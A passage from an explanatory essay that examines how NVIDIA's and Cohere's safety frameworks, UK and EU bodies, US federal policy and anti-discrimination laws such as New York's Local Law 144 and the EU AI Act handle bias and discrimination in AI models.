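The chip maker NVIDIA and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, include discrimination in their safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues list NVIDIA's category as "unlawful discrimination at scale". NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) calls it "at-scale discrimination" and lists it alongside cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation as a possible hazard of frontier models. The document took effect in August 2025, when NVIDIA said it was not developing any frontier models.

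Under its framework, NVIDIA scores each model from 1 to 5 for its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy, and the highest of the three scores becomes the model's risk category. Only category 5 requires a committee's approval. Silva and Oduro write that discrimination under this framework leads to mandatory review by an independent ethics committee, but that isn't quite right, because bias in a model's test results doesn't change its category. A frontier model goes into category 5 even if it shows no bias. A model that only generates text for lenders through a simple interface would be in category 2, where engineers just have to document their test results, however biased those results are.

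NVIDIA also scores individual hazards, using the formula

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The maximum is 64. The table applies it to two invented hazards that differ only in how quickly the harm appears.

| | Bias that builds up slowly | Sudden failure |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 4 (high) | 4 (high) |
| Duration | 2 (permanent) | 2 (permanent) |
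| Speed of onset | 0.5 (gradual) | 2 (instantaneous) |
| Detectability | 1 (hard to detect) | 1 (hard to detect) |
| Predictability | 1 (uniform) | 1 (uniform) |
| Risk score | 4 × 2.5 × 2 = 20 | 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 |

The formula gives a lower score to harm that accumulates gradually, as discrimination in hiring or lending usually does. It also leaves out how many people a hazard affects and how badly it hurts them, even though the framework is concerned with discrimination "at scale". NVIDIA suggests testing for bias with public benchmarks such as BBQ, the stereotype test on which leading models had near-perfect scores, but it sets no score that a model must reach.

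Cohere (2025) treats discrimination as the most serious of its example risks, at least in the setting where it expects customers to use its models. It rates both the likelihood and the severity of a discriminatory outcome as high when human resources managers use a model to summarise résumés. It rates the likelihood of malicious uses, such as writing malware, as low, because businesses usually control what their staff do with such tools. Unlike most safety documents, it also recognises that excessive caution can harm a group, for instance if a model discriminates by refusing to summarise non-English résumés more often than English ones.

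Cohere's rule for releasing a model is weaker than this analysis suggests. It considers a model ready when tests show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions. Suppose the last version led managers to shortlist 30% of one group and 20% of an equally qualified group. A new version with the same ten-point gap would pass. Small declines could also add up over several releases if Cohere compares each version only with the one before. Cohere can't monitor models that customers run on their own computers, so it tells those customers that monitoring is their responsibility.

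So neither company commits to act when unequal treatment reaches a particular level. Silva and Oduro's complaint about most frameworks also applies to the two they name as exceptions.

### How public bodies define their remits

Some public bodies no longer treat bias as part of their safety work. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, prime minister Rishi Sunak said it would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

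Ten days later, technology secretary Peter Kyle wrote to a parliamentary committee that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias (Kyle, 2025). He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce discrimination, and work on AI assurance, which concerns safe and responsible adoption. As he describes them, neither tests leading models for bias. The institute does test leading models, so Britain may have kept its support for fairness research but given up the chance to examine the most widely used systems for bias.

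It is unclear how much this changed in practice. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. If Hogarth is right, the institute had done little bias testing that could be cut. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, was "deeply concerned" about the cut and told The Independent it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to deal with such risks.

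The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* also dropped bias as a subject, but bias still comes up in its account of safeguards. Bengio and colleagues write that human error and bias limit preference training, that cultural biases in content moderation make training data harder to filter, and that some chatbots are more likely to act harmfully in languages that are rare in their training data. Many people in the Global South speak those languages. Bengio and colleagues also call for research on how well safeguards work for different communities. A policymaker could learn from the report that safeguards protect people unequally, but very little about discrimination in hiring or lending.

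The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and more than two dozen had signed it by December 2025. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of them, but "discriminatory bias" appears in a separate list of model tendencies that could contribute to a large-scale risk. Developers must also consider whether a model threatens fundamental rights.

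A developer that follows the code must therefore consider bias but may decide that it isn't a large-scale risk. Raman and colleagues argue that the code prioritises serious incidents and malfunctions over the combined effect of many biased answers, which is where discrimination usually appears.

### What "bias" means in US federal policy

The US government's rules about bias in language models mostly concern political ideology. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". The order includes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the ideological biases it aims to keep out, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025).

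In December 2025 the White House budget office issued a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), to tell agencies how to apply the order. The Energy Department put the memo into effect in May 2026 with a document of the same title (Department of Energy, 2026). These rules have some force because suppliers that break the new contract terms could lose their contracts.

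The rules could discourage some debiasing. A supplier that trained an image generator to show more women as engineers might worry that an agency would call this a social agenda. Correcting a speech recognition program that makes more errors for Black speakers should be easier to defend, since it makes the program more accurate. Suppliers may not want to find out which corrections an agency would accept. One person Reuel and colleagues interviewed in 2025 had already said that their company played down bias because of the political climate.

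Other federal changes affect discrimination more directly. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces workplace discrimination laws, is close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid discriminating by accident, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are probably the 1978 guidelines that contain the 80% rule of thumb for comparing selection rates. *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 3 December 2026) reports that the administration scrapped more than 100 Education Department guidance documents, including one on AI bias.

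President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked, referred to fairness and civil rights, but Raman and colleagues describe those references as broad and aspirational, with no specific requirements.

### Laws that apply to whoever uses the model

Withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal the law it explains. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids some employment practices that look neutral but exclude members of one group more often than others without a good reason connected to the job. Lawyers call this "disparate impact". The applicant doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. This helps when software made the decision, because nobody may be able to explain it adequately (Burrows, 2026, *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*). Burrows, a former chair of the commission, says the law applies the same test to software as to any other screening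 device, namely whether it measures what the job requires.

Unlike frontier frameworks, this approach applies to the actual hiring process and doesn't require proof that the harm was catastrophic. It could bring fairness research into products because an employer facing a lawsuit has a reason to ask its supplier for evidence.

The Trump administration has attacked this part of civil rights law, and federal agencies may now do less to enforce it. In their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and other states, 14 in all, reply that the president cannot use executive orders to rewrite laws that Congress passed, and that states and private individuals can still bring cases. But *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* (Brown, 2026) reports that civil rights advocates fear new federal policies will make it harder for states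 to regulate discriminatory AI.

Private lawsuits have a practical limit, because rejected applicants rarely find out how software scored them or anyone else. New York City tried to supply this information with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. An employer that relies heavily on an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool in advance. The auditor calculates

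impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

for sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of these. Checking combinations would expose the program in the earlier example of fairness gerrymandering, which gives Black women an impact ratio of 0.2. However, the law doesn't require audits for disability or age, and it sets no minimum ratio. An employer that published a ratio of 0.2 would have complied with Local Law 144, though it would have given applicants strong evidence for a discrimination claim under other laws.

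Few employers seem to publish audit reports or notices to candidates. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The others may still have been complying with the law. Some may not use automated hiring tools, and others may have decided that their tool doesn't influence decisions enough for the law to apply, a judgement the law largely leaves to them. Outsiders can't tell these employers from ones that are breaking the law, which makes it hard to enforce.

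In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

The EU's AI Act requires more. It classes software for recruiting and judging workers as "high-risk". Suppliers must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them. Employers must assign trained people to oversee the system and tell workers and applicants about its use. Some organisations, including public bodies and lenders, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Raman and colleagues object that the Act's criteria for "high-risk" emphasise health and safety more than bias.

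The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027. Even with the earlier date, there would be little record of compliance by the end of 2026. New York's experience suggests that the results will depend on whether regulators can find out who uses these systems.

### Whether discrimination should count as a safety problem

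Those who want safety frameworks to include discrimination, such as Silva and Oduro, expect the safety label to bring more tests and more research funding. Inclusion would also make a bias test harder to drop. If OpenAI's framework had required the first-person fairness test and the company had left the result out of a system card, people could have asked whether it had broken a published commitment. But the benefit depends on companies keeping their word, and Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

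Including discrimination in a safety framework doesn't force a company to neglect weapons or loss of control, since NVIDIA's framework covers both kinds of danger. One objection to including it is that safety work would lose its focus. Britain's government said that a narrower remit made its institute's purpose "clearer than ever", and Bengio and colleagues argue that careful analysis is especially valuable for new risks because so much about them is uncertain. Cohere's framework gives the objection some support, because the company concentrates on harms that it can measure today and declines to set thresholds for catastrophic ones, where it thinks the research is immature. A safety researcher could reasonably fear that other companies would use everyday harms as an excuse to do less about catastrophic ones.

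Fairness advocates have a different objection, that safety teams would let companies define and measure discrimination for themselves. Wisniak (2025) warns in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* that debiasing already lets companies decide what counts as discrimination, when it has happened and what to do about it, although these decisions should belong to policymakers and the affected communities. Wisniak prefers human rights law, which binds governments and gives victims a right to a remedy. Silva and Oduro themselves complain that companies design frontier frameworks internally, without consulting communities. If companies added discrimination to their frameworks in the same way, they might settle for a high score on the BBQ bias benchmark. They could then present a model as safe for everyone while an employer used it to reject disabled applicants.

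The case for covering discrimination in safety frameworks is strongest where a safety measure causes the unequal treatment. A filter that blocks harmless messages in African American English, or misses abuse aimed at disabled people, is a faulty safeguard by any definition of safety, and the developer controls it and can test it before release. A framework could require developers to report a guardrail's error rate for each group and dialect whenever they report the overall rate. Discrimination in hiring depends much more on what the employer does, so a duty on employers is likely to achieve more there, provided developers must give them enough access and information to test the model in their own hiring process.
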